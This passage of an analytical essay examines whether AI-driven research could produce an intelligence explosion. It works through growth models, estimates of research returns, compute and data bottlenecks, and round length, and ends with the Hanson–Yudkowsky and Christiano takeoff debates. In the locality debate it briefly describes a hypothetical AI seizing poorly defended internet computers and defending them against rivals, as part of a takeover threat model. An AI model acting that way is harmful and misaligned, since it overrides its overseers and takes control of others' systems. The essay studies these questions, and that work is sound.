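This is close to Bostrom's fraction, effort divided by difficulty, with exponents added. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate a fixed-size team can achieve by about 24%. The growth rate therefore keeps falling if the number of human researchers stays constant, which is Thorstad's point about ideas in mathematical form.

AI changes what L is. In these models *A* stands for the efficiency of AI software, the amount of AI work that one chip can do, and C for the stock of computing power. If AI does all the research, then

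L = C × *A*

so the chips that run a million AI researchers today will run two million once efficiency has doubled. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of change of *A* = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

With the stock of chips fixed, δ × C<sup>λ</sup> is constant, and whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. Efficiency grows by a rising percentage each year if p is above 1, by the same percentage if p equals 1, and by a shrinking percentage if p is below 1.

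Chan and colleagues use a different number, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Both p and r are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so they share a threshold. Away from that threshold they differ, since p depends on the difference between λ and β and r depends on their ratio. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p.

The ratio r is useful because researchers can estimate it from history. If research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort. The "about five" for computer chips was a value of r. The difference between λ and β determines how soon anything dramatic happens, but finding it takes more information.

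### Two cases, and why r gives no date

Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and efficiency starts out tripling every year. In the equations, that is a growth rate of about 1.1 a year, the natural logarithm of 3. *A* starts at 1, and t is time in years.

In case A, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Each time efficiency doubles, the larger workforce raises the growth rate by 52% and the scarcity of ideas lowers it by 24%. The net effect is a rise of about 15%. Solving the equation gives

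*A* = (1 − 0.22t)<sup>−5</sup>

The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 4.1 years. After 4.5 years, the expression in brackets reaches zero and the formula goes to infinity.

In case B, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so r is 0.8 and p is 0.9. A doubling of efficiency now raises the growth rate by 32% through the extra labour and lowers it by 29% through the scarcity of ideas, which comes to a net fall of about 7%. The solution is

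*A* = (1 + 0.11t)<sup>10</sup>

and the pace halves after 9.1 years. By then efficiency has risen about a thousandfold.

| Years | Efficiency, steady tripling | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 220 | 17 |
| 4 | 81 | 40,000 | 38 |

After one year the two cases differ by only about a fifth, so an outside observer with rough measurements would struggle to tell which was which. They differ a thousandfold after four years.

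The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or fades, but not how soon. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, r is still 1.5, but the difference between them is half as large, and the tenfold pace arrives after 8.2 years instead of 4.1. The starting rate matters just as much, because doubling it halves the time to reach any given pace. Similarly, in the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k determined whether the reaction grew, but k alone did not determine how fast. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a few neutrons that emerge late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k and no dependence on late neutrons, they would have doubled every tenth of a second.

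Chan and colleagues use a slightly lower r than case A but arrive at a much earlier date, partly because their λ and β are further apart. They take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, both averages of published central estimates. This makes r about 1.4, but the difference between λ and β is 0.39, almost twice that in case A, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. They also assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, compared with about seven in case A. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

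Case A would reach the tenfold pace in 2.6 years if it began as fast as theirs, and the larger difference between λ and β accounts for the rest of the gap. Their λ of 1.40 is above Jones's limit. It implies that twice as many researchers do more than twice as much, although the usual worry is that they get in each other's way. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same moves the date from 17 months to about 23. The change is modest, but it shows that the timing depends partly on a quantity that r leaves out.

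The cases also differ in how much room for improvement they need. At the tenfold pace, software is a few hundred times as efficient as at the start in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, and 100,000 times as efficient in case A. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as computing approaches its physical limits, but nobody knows how far off those limits are. A slow acceleration is more likely to reach them before it becomes alarming.

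### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, so every estimate of r comes from past research by people. The calculation by Chan and colleagues rests on Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill compared growth in research labour with growth in training efficiency, measured by the drop in computing needed to train a system to a given level. They measured labour by counting the different people who had published papers in the subfield. Their central values of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last interval is entirely above 1.

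Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), divided the growth in software efficiency in several domains by the growth in research inputs, and gave a range of 1 to 4 for the ratio. Davidson and Houlden (2025) made estimates from computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues (2024) from chess programs. Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), compared these estimates and added one of his own.

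| Estimate | Area | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

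Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. Several of the estimates draw on the same few histories of progress, so they are less independent than they look in a table.

The growth equation requires the efficiency of running AI systems, because that determines how many researchers the chips can support, but most of the estimates use training efficiency instead. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown how similar the returns are on the two measures, so this substitution could make the estimates too high or too low. The very fast growth in computing power over the period the data cover is more likely to have made them too high. Some software advances help only at large scale, so part of the progress attributed to research may be due to bigger machines. One study that Tadepalli uses retrained old designs with and without particular innovations.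 It accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold in eleven years. If the number of chips stopped growing, as is assumed in a software-driven intelligence explosion, progress might be closer to the 2.6-fold gain than to the 6,930-fold one.

Other faults could bias the estimates downward. Most of them leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and better tools for the finished model. Counting authors could bias the estimates in either direction, depending on whether the neighbouring fields left out of the count grew faster or slower. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked these equations against growth of a few percent a year, so applying them to an industry that triples its efficiency annually is already an extrapolation,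 even before any explosion starts.

### More researchers or better ones

In all these models *A* measures efficiency, so, as Ord points out, they describe a growing number of researchers of roughly human ability, a "labour explosion", rather than an explosion of intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves cleverer and would presumably choose the best mixture of the two. But that still leaves no model of the intelligence explosion that Good and Yudkowsky wrote about. Chan and colleagues can include gains in ability only by assuming, as they admit, that a more capable AI counts as a proportionally larger number of researchers.

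Tadepalli disputes the standard equation's assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

He replaces the single pool of labour with a range of research tasks, some of which AI can do and others only people can. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. Research needs every kind of task, so doing more of one cannot make up for a lack of another.

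In Tadepalli's model, a software-driven intelligence explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the work that people still have to do eventually limits the pace of the whole project, much as under Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to spread the same amount of computing across them, so the total supply of AI labour does not grow. Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for each, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower of the two.

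The efficiency return is the usual r, applied to the efficiency of running models. Tadepalli pools four sources to get efficiency growth of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and estimates, mainly from the headcount of AI laboratories, that research labour grew by 0.86 a year (about 2.4-fold). Dividing efficiency growth by labour growth gives 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. If the efficiency return were about 7% lower, the best estimate would fall below the threshold of 1.

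Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer, and credits 46% of the horizon's growth to software. He then uses 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how working time divides between short tasks and long ones. On his figures each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains. The capability return comes out at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. (The median across his simulations is lower, at 2.01.)

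Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, only the return for capability was in 37%, only the return for efficiency was in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%. He warns that the 49% is only the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Both returns were above 1 in none of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten.

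The idea that both conditions must hold seems sounder than the numbers. METR's tasks are predefined, timed tests, mostly in software, and may be a poor guide to how a laboratory's researchers spend their days. The model also depends on a cleaner division between what AI can and cannot do than exists in practice. It assumes that people always keep some share of the work, however small. Tadepalli himself says it is unsuited to a world in which AI does everything, which is the situation that the estimates of r for full automation describe. The model also does not separately represent an AI with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue, and would count that judgement only as greater efficiency at a task people can already do.

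### Acceleration without a vertical wall

When p is above 1, *A* reaches infinity on a definite date in the growth equation. This result depends on the choice to make the rate of improvement a power of *A*. Ord shows that growth can accelerate under other equations without reaching infinity on any definite date, so the result doesn't prove that the whole approach is absurd, as critics sometimes claim.

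The proof adds up the time each doubling takes. In case A, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. Times that shrink by a fixed percentage have a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings take 4.5 years in total. Ord considers a rate of improvement equal to *A* × log(*A*) instead. The doublings still get shorter, but roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of those fractions grows without limit. Infinitely many doublings then take infinitely long, so *A* stays finite on every date.

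Growth of this kind still overtakes every exponential. If *A* starts at 2, it is about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. Anyone living through it would care little that *A* never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Ord gives one way this could happen. If each AI researcher gained a little from the work of all the others, so that individual output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, total output would follow his formula. He concedes that even a little duplicated effort or depletion of ideas could easily push growth out of this narrow zone. But the zone becomes much wider once the equations account for the time each round of improvement takes.

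The distinction affects how to read early signs. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a run to infinity, but if the pattern continued, it would not reach infinity in any finite time. An estimate of p above 1 has the same limitation, because it covers only the measured range, and returns further up could be better or worse. Ord also warns against taking comfort from the lack of a wall. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, the loop would fail the second premise, which requires continuing acceleration, but each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

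## What could slow the loop, and how strong it was in 2026

The estimates of r assume that only the growing difficulty of finding new ideas holds research back. But a laboratory can also run short of chips to test its ideas on or data to train its models with. AI may be unable to do some of the work, and some steps take months however many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues list these frictions alongside diminishing returns. Any of them could make the loop fade, or settle at a steady pace, even if r is well above 1.

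### Chips for experiments

Researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the number of chips stays the same, so each researcher has fewer chips for experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other, and complements if it doesn't. A house can be heated with either gas or electricity, so those are substitutes. Taxis and taxi drivers are complements, since a firm with ten cars gains little by hiring a hundred drivers. Thinking substitutes for the chips used to run experiments if researchers with more time can pick the most informative experiment and make it small. But ideas that work in small models may often fail in large ones, in which case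 somebody has to run the large test anyway.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), puts a number on this. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labour. If the two matter equally, the standard formula is

research output = [½ × K<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½ × L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

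If K and L both start at 1 and L rises a hundredfold while K stays fixed, output rises about 30-fold when σ is 2, and tenfold as σ approaches 1. When σ is 0.5, output does not quite double, and even infinitely many researchers would only double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined this formula with the growth equation. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only the earlier condition, that λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires software progress to make further ideas so much easier to find that a fixed team of people could set one off without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, so their forecast depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

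Epoch AI argued that complements are common elsewhere in the economy and that people should expect something similar in AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a reply to such arguments, quotes Epoch as saying it knew of no good estimate.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that the more readily a company switches to whichever input gets cheaper, the better that input replaces the other. Over that decade computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. When pay rose 1% relative to the price of computing, computing per employee rose by about 2.6%. That puts σ at 2.58, which would make computing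 and researchers good substitutes.

They then counted experiments instead of calculations, measuring a company's research chips by how many training runs the size of the latest models' they could support. This reversed the result. Each calculation got cheaper, but the leading models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing as experiments became more expensive, so they probably can't do without it. This count gives a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

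Which of the two answers is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at enormous scale, but they can already predict some things about large models from very small ones.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development computing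 going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the result would change little, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the result could be wrong. The first estimate depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1.

The value of σ may not be constant. Whitfill has suggested in an online discussion that it could fall as an industry grows, in which case progress might accelerate sharply for a while and then die down. That would be a problem for the fast-takeoff argument, which depends on the acceleration lasting until the system is far beyond human ability.

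### Ways round a shortage of chips

The most obvious remedy is to learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, a company could run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed factor like this only raises the starting level. The loop would keep accelerating only if AI researchers continued to get better at drawing conclusions from small tests. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion. They also mention, as possible remedies, research that relies less on computing and improvements to algorithms that need no experiments.

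Computing could also run short in the final training run. Many software advances help mainly large models, as the gap between the 6,930-fold and 2.6-fold gains showed. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a level set by the computing available for training. If the number of chips stopped growing, a million AI researchers could design methods that nobody had the computers to use. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation of why past advances favored large models. Companies expected ever larger models, so they had reason to look for methods that suit large models. Researchers who knew that the number of chips would stay fixed might look for other methods and find them.

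The supply of chips doesn't have to stay fixed either, because better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think such loops are clearly operating already, with the world's stock of AI chips growing about 3.3-fold a year. They expect these loops to be slower than the software loop, since factories and data centres take time to build and other people can object to them. They report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

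An experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of people, or asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

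### Running out of data

Models need training data as well as computing hardware. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Companies can pay experts to write more examples, but experts will struggle to show a model how to do something better than any person can.

In maths and programming, companies get round this by training models on their own successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. The same method suits AI research, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it works better. It is harder to use in biology, where experiments can be slow and expensive and their results unclear.

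People disagree about how much of past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge argues that most of it did, and a study in which Ho and others found that most new methods make better use of existing data. The difference matters for what AI researchers could do next. Filtering bad text out of a training set seems to help once. Building new practice problems with checkable answers could continue for a long time, and AI systems might do a good part of that work.

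A shortage of data in only some fields could produce a lopsided explosion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to run. A system might become superhuman at making training code more efficient while remaining mediocre at running a hospital. Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited computing power, a system trained by current methods might not succeed at tasks where no simple procedure can score the answers.

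This is a difficulty for the second premise, that the system ends up far past human ability at more than writing software. But a system that excelled at AI research might discover how to learn from a handful of examples, as people do, which would remove most of the shortage.

### The tasks that people still do

Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a new model 100 times faster than people did, and the remaining 10% still goes at the old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 10.9 days, with 0.9 days for the automated part and 10 for the rest. That is about nine times faster, close to the tenfold limit that Amdahl's law sets in this case. But if AI took over half of the remaining work and also did it 100 times faster, the project would go about 17 times faster than with people alone.

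After a certain point, automating another task helps more than speeding up the tasks that AI already does. Chan and colleagues report a model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. Nobody has data on which tasks will take longest to automate, or how much they would slow everything else.

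The ninefold figure also assumes that a project needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. Laboratories have more freedom than that. If a company lacks people with the judgement to pick the ten best ideas out of a thousand, it could have AI test all thousand. Tadepalli has a formula for the limit on research output when AI labour is unlimited but people still do some of the tasks:

limit = (1 / share of tasks left to people)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

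The limit is a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone, and σ now describes how well one research task can stand in for another. With 10% of tasks left to people, the limit is tenfold if σ is 0, about 370-fold at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, and over 700,000-fold at 0.83, the top of his range. The central value comes from a model of the whole economy, not from any AI laboratory. The last 10% of the work could therefore be a severe constraint or hardly any constraint, and the evidence does not yet favour either possibility.

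Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will speed up some parts of model-making much more than others, and that progress will come in spurts as a result. From outside, a spurt could look exactly like the beginning of an intelligence explosion. AI should do best where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Some of those gains have low ceilings. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Once AI has used up such gains, the pace depends on the parts it has not improved.

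### How long one round takes

The training run is usually the longest step that extra researchers cannot speed up. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson treat retraining and the fixed stock of chips as the two major obstacles. They conclude that both would slow progress, but that plausible workarounds might still allow an intelligence explosion.

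Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions. The growth equations leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous, as if a model's successor started helping as soon as anyone had a good idea.

If each round takes three months and doubles capability, capability rises 16-fold every year. If the gains themselves grow, so that the year's four rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, it rises about 33,000-fold in that year. Capability still can't become infinite, because a year holds only four rounds and each adds a finite amount.

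For improvement to reach infinity by a definite date, the rounds have to get shorter. If the first takes 3 months, the second 1.5, the third 0.75 and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into 6 months. Ord proves that a fixed improvement each round is then enough, and even a shrinking one can be, as long as the total has no upper limit. He credits an early version of the argument to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the faster researchers need one year for the next and six months for the one after, and the whole series takes four years.

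Real rounds cannot keep getting shorter forever. If no round can be shorter than a week, the first four rounds in the series that begins with three months last about 13, 6.5, 3.3 and 1.6 weeks, and every later round lasts one week. The acceleration stops after about five and a half months. Growth then continues at a steady doubling every week, or about a thousandfold increase every ten weeks, for as long as it lasts.

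So the length of the minimum matters more than its existence. If each round took three months, doubling once per round would give 16-fold growth a year. If each took one month, growth would be about 4,000-fold. That difference would matter a great deal to outsiders trying to organise a response.

Ord thinks a minimum length for each round is especially likely because the quick loops do little on their own. An agent can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the model stays the same. Designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate at first as AI took over the work, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off.

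Developers can shorten the rounds by improving a model after its main training run or by using methods that reach a given level with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. A company that learns to train twice as efficiently can finish in half the time or use the full time to make a better model, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

Ord argues convincingly that the acceleration would not literally run to infinity. His argument is weaker against the second premise, which only requires the acceleration to carry the system far past human ability. A few months of progressively shorter rounds, followed by a year of weekly or even monthly doublings, might well be enough.

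### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, tried to estimate how strong the loop already is. They asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if nobody added more staff or chips. Their model follows one trip around the loop and multiplies three responses.

One is the return to research, or how much more efficient software becomes as research effort grows. They take research effort and software efficiency to have each roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of effort doubles efficiency. Another is how much capability rises with efficiency. They find that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale combining the results of many tests. The last is how much research effort increases when a model gains one point. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points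 have to double research effort again, which takes an increase of roughly 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to become roughly 15% more productive when its staff switched from Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

Nobody has measured the last response directly, but Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

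The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the authors say. It comes from the kind of staff survey that METR had judged to be weak evidence, and faster engineers speed up only part of a research programme that also depends on chips. In another survey, technical workers reported 1.4-fold to twofold gains, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive.

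The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but the same paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If the tenfold figure were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and a 9% response would already be above it. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the paper assumes, each unit of effort is producing less progress, and the threshold should be higher.

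An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the response over those points would have been 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence of a late rise, from an Anthropic comparison of decisions about what to do next in a research project. The company's best model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. For these reasons, the paper does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

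Its conclusion about the present still seems the best available guess. It is compatible with METR's estimate that AI had helped roughly double Anthropic's pace, since a company could move twice as fast with AI and still slow down if it stopped hiring people and buying chips.

### Reading the pace of progress

If the loop were getting strong, AI progress should speed up, and by METR's time-horizon measure, it has. Tadepalli gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time at about three months since 2024.

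AI systems doing research probably did not cause most of that. In January 2025 AI still wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved, so it can hardly explain an acceleration that began the year before. More than half of the horizon's growth comes from extra computing, according to the figures Tadepalli uses, and Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at leading laboratories was growing two- to threefold a year. A laboratory that gains chips and people each year should progress rapidly even without AI's help.

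The horizon has also become hard to measure just when it would be most useful. Ord notes that METR's longest tasks take humans only 16 hours, and METR says that its current test cannot measure horizons beyond that. The best systems now complete some research tasks that take experts days. Chan and colleagues say that extending the trend would bring projects of several months within reach by mid-2028, but that is far beyond the range the test can measure. Adding longer tasks would help only up to a point. Ord observes that a system could in principle reach an infinite horizon simply by no longer making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, and still be slow to learn anything new.

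The growth rate of software efficiency would be a better guide. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. To calculate the rate for current models, researchers need to know how much computing was used to train them, and Cunningham and colleagues say these figures have been scarce and uncertain since 2024.

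## Whether one system would get far ahead of all others

The third premise is that the gains of a takeoff stay with one system or project. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for weeks in late 2008, in alternating posts on the blog they shared. Hanson was willing to believe that machines would make the world economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one small project could outgrow everyone else.

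### Hanson and Yudkowsky on locality

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to spend millions on a set of tools that help improve one another, to keep the main improvements to itself, and to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped improve other tools, he wrote, and the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

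Hanson thought UberTool would fail because a tool becomes effective through thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and a secretive team cuts itself off from most of those insights. He thought an AI would likewise need a great deal of content as well as a good design. By content he meant facts and anything else that helps a mind direct its attention, such as a sense of which patterns to look for. He thought no project could produce all of that alone, so groups that shared their work would usually beat groups that started from scratch.

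Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a competition gets ahead, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. The gap tends to be large if each win makes the next one easier or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and small if firms buy parts from one another, follow shared standards or cannot keep their methods secret. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the results of farming and industry were much less lopsided. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily.

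Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. One addition was how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own next round, which he thought helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Another was whether rivals can use the same resource at once. Many people can use a good design at the same time, but an AI that seizes the poorly defended computers on the internet can then defend them against other AIs.

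Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the relative importance of architecture and content. Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. He thought a well-designed mind could learn what it needed from a small group of teachers and, later, from the mass of electronic data. In his view, Hanson was imagining a large population of specialised AIs that together could do everything people do, though none could do it alone. He compared this to a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He argued that a system with human-like skill at biology research would need so much general ability that it could learn many other jobs too.

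He also thought AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, so they in effect think in different languages. Even if both ran the same source code, they would need a special language to exchange their knowledge, and the exchange would be much harder if their designs differed. A programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug into a new program.

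Yudkowsky expected the same barrier to apply to improvements in code. An AI could install a change in itself far more easily than it could adapt the change for a rival with a different design, so the gains, and any further gains they made possible, would stay with the AI that made them. Only AIs sophisticated enough to work on AI theory could trade improvements freely, and he thought one system would probably have taken off before several of those existed.

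Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts with a wide variety of designs and then converges on a few. Early engineers tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Researchers trying to publish papers have little reason to make their systems compatible, he wrote, but companies selling software do. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby doesn't do something similar. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to expect, and that adults direct their attention and tell them things.

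Yudkowsky's point about the apple applies less to copying than to trade. A company that hears of a rival's training method can try it in its next model without translating any of the rival model's thoughts. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the whole system, including everything it has learned. So the difficulty of exchanging ideas between AIs would protect a leader only if the leader also kept its methods and files secret.

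Hanson also objected that the world has roughly ten billion people, so a system able to take it over would have to become something like ten billion times as capable as one person, having presumably started out far less capable than one. Yudkowsky, who did not expect all of that improvement in a week, allowed some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. On that timetable, the project would have to stay ahead through several years of fairly ordinary development before the fast part began.

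Even if Hanson was right that AIs would share improvements with one another, Yudkowsky did not think people would be safe. The AIs would have no easy way to pass those improvements on to human brains, which weren't designed to be upgraded. People would be like a country that can't adopt any of the new technologies.

Hanson has kept to his position. In 2014, after Bostrom's book came out, he asked how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, when everyone else was also trying their best. In a 2024 debate he said that small parts of the world find it hard to grow faster than the world as a whole. He thought growth came from collecting innovations and spreading them, and that the spreading mattered more. He still expected growth to accelerate drastically at some point, with the economy's doubling time falling from about 15 years to perhaps two months.

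Hanson's opponent in that debate answered that a superintelligent AI could spread an innovation from one part of itself to another in under a millisecond. He also pointed out that only the human part of the world has been growing together, while apes have been losing their habitat. These points show what could happen once such an AI exists, but they do not answer Hanson's question of how one project would build it well before the others.

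### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a different sceptical argument, based on investors' incentives. If an AI could transform the world, a slightly worse one would probably be worth a fortune too, and with so many people looking for ways to profit, somebody would build the worse one first. The same applies to the version before that. The most powerful system would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed, with competitors not far behind it.

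Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though it would not feel slow. Under his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the dispute, output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A slow takeoff would give governments some years of unmistakable upheaval in which to react. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about one chance in three.

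Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, largely in online chats. Christiano expected AI to develop like aircraft, computers or semiconductors, which started small and improved as industries grew up around them. He said Yudkowsky seemed to expect something like nuclear weapons, which were the most extreme case Christiano found plausible.

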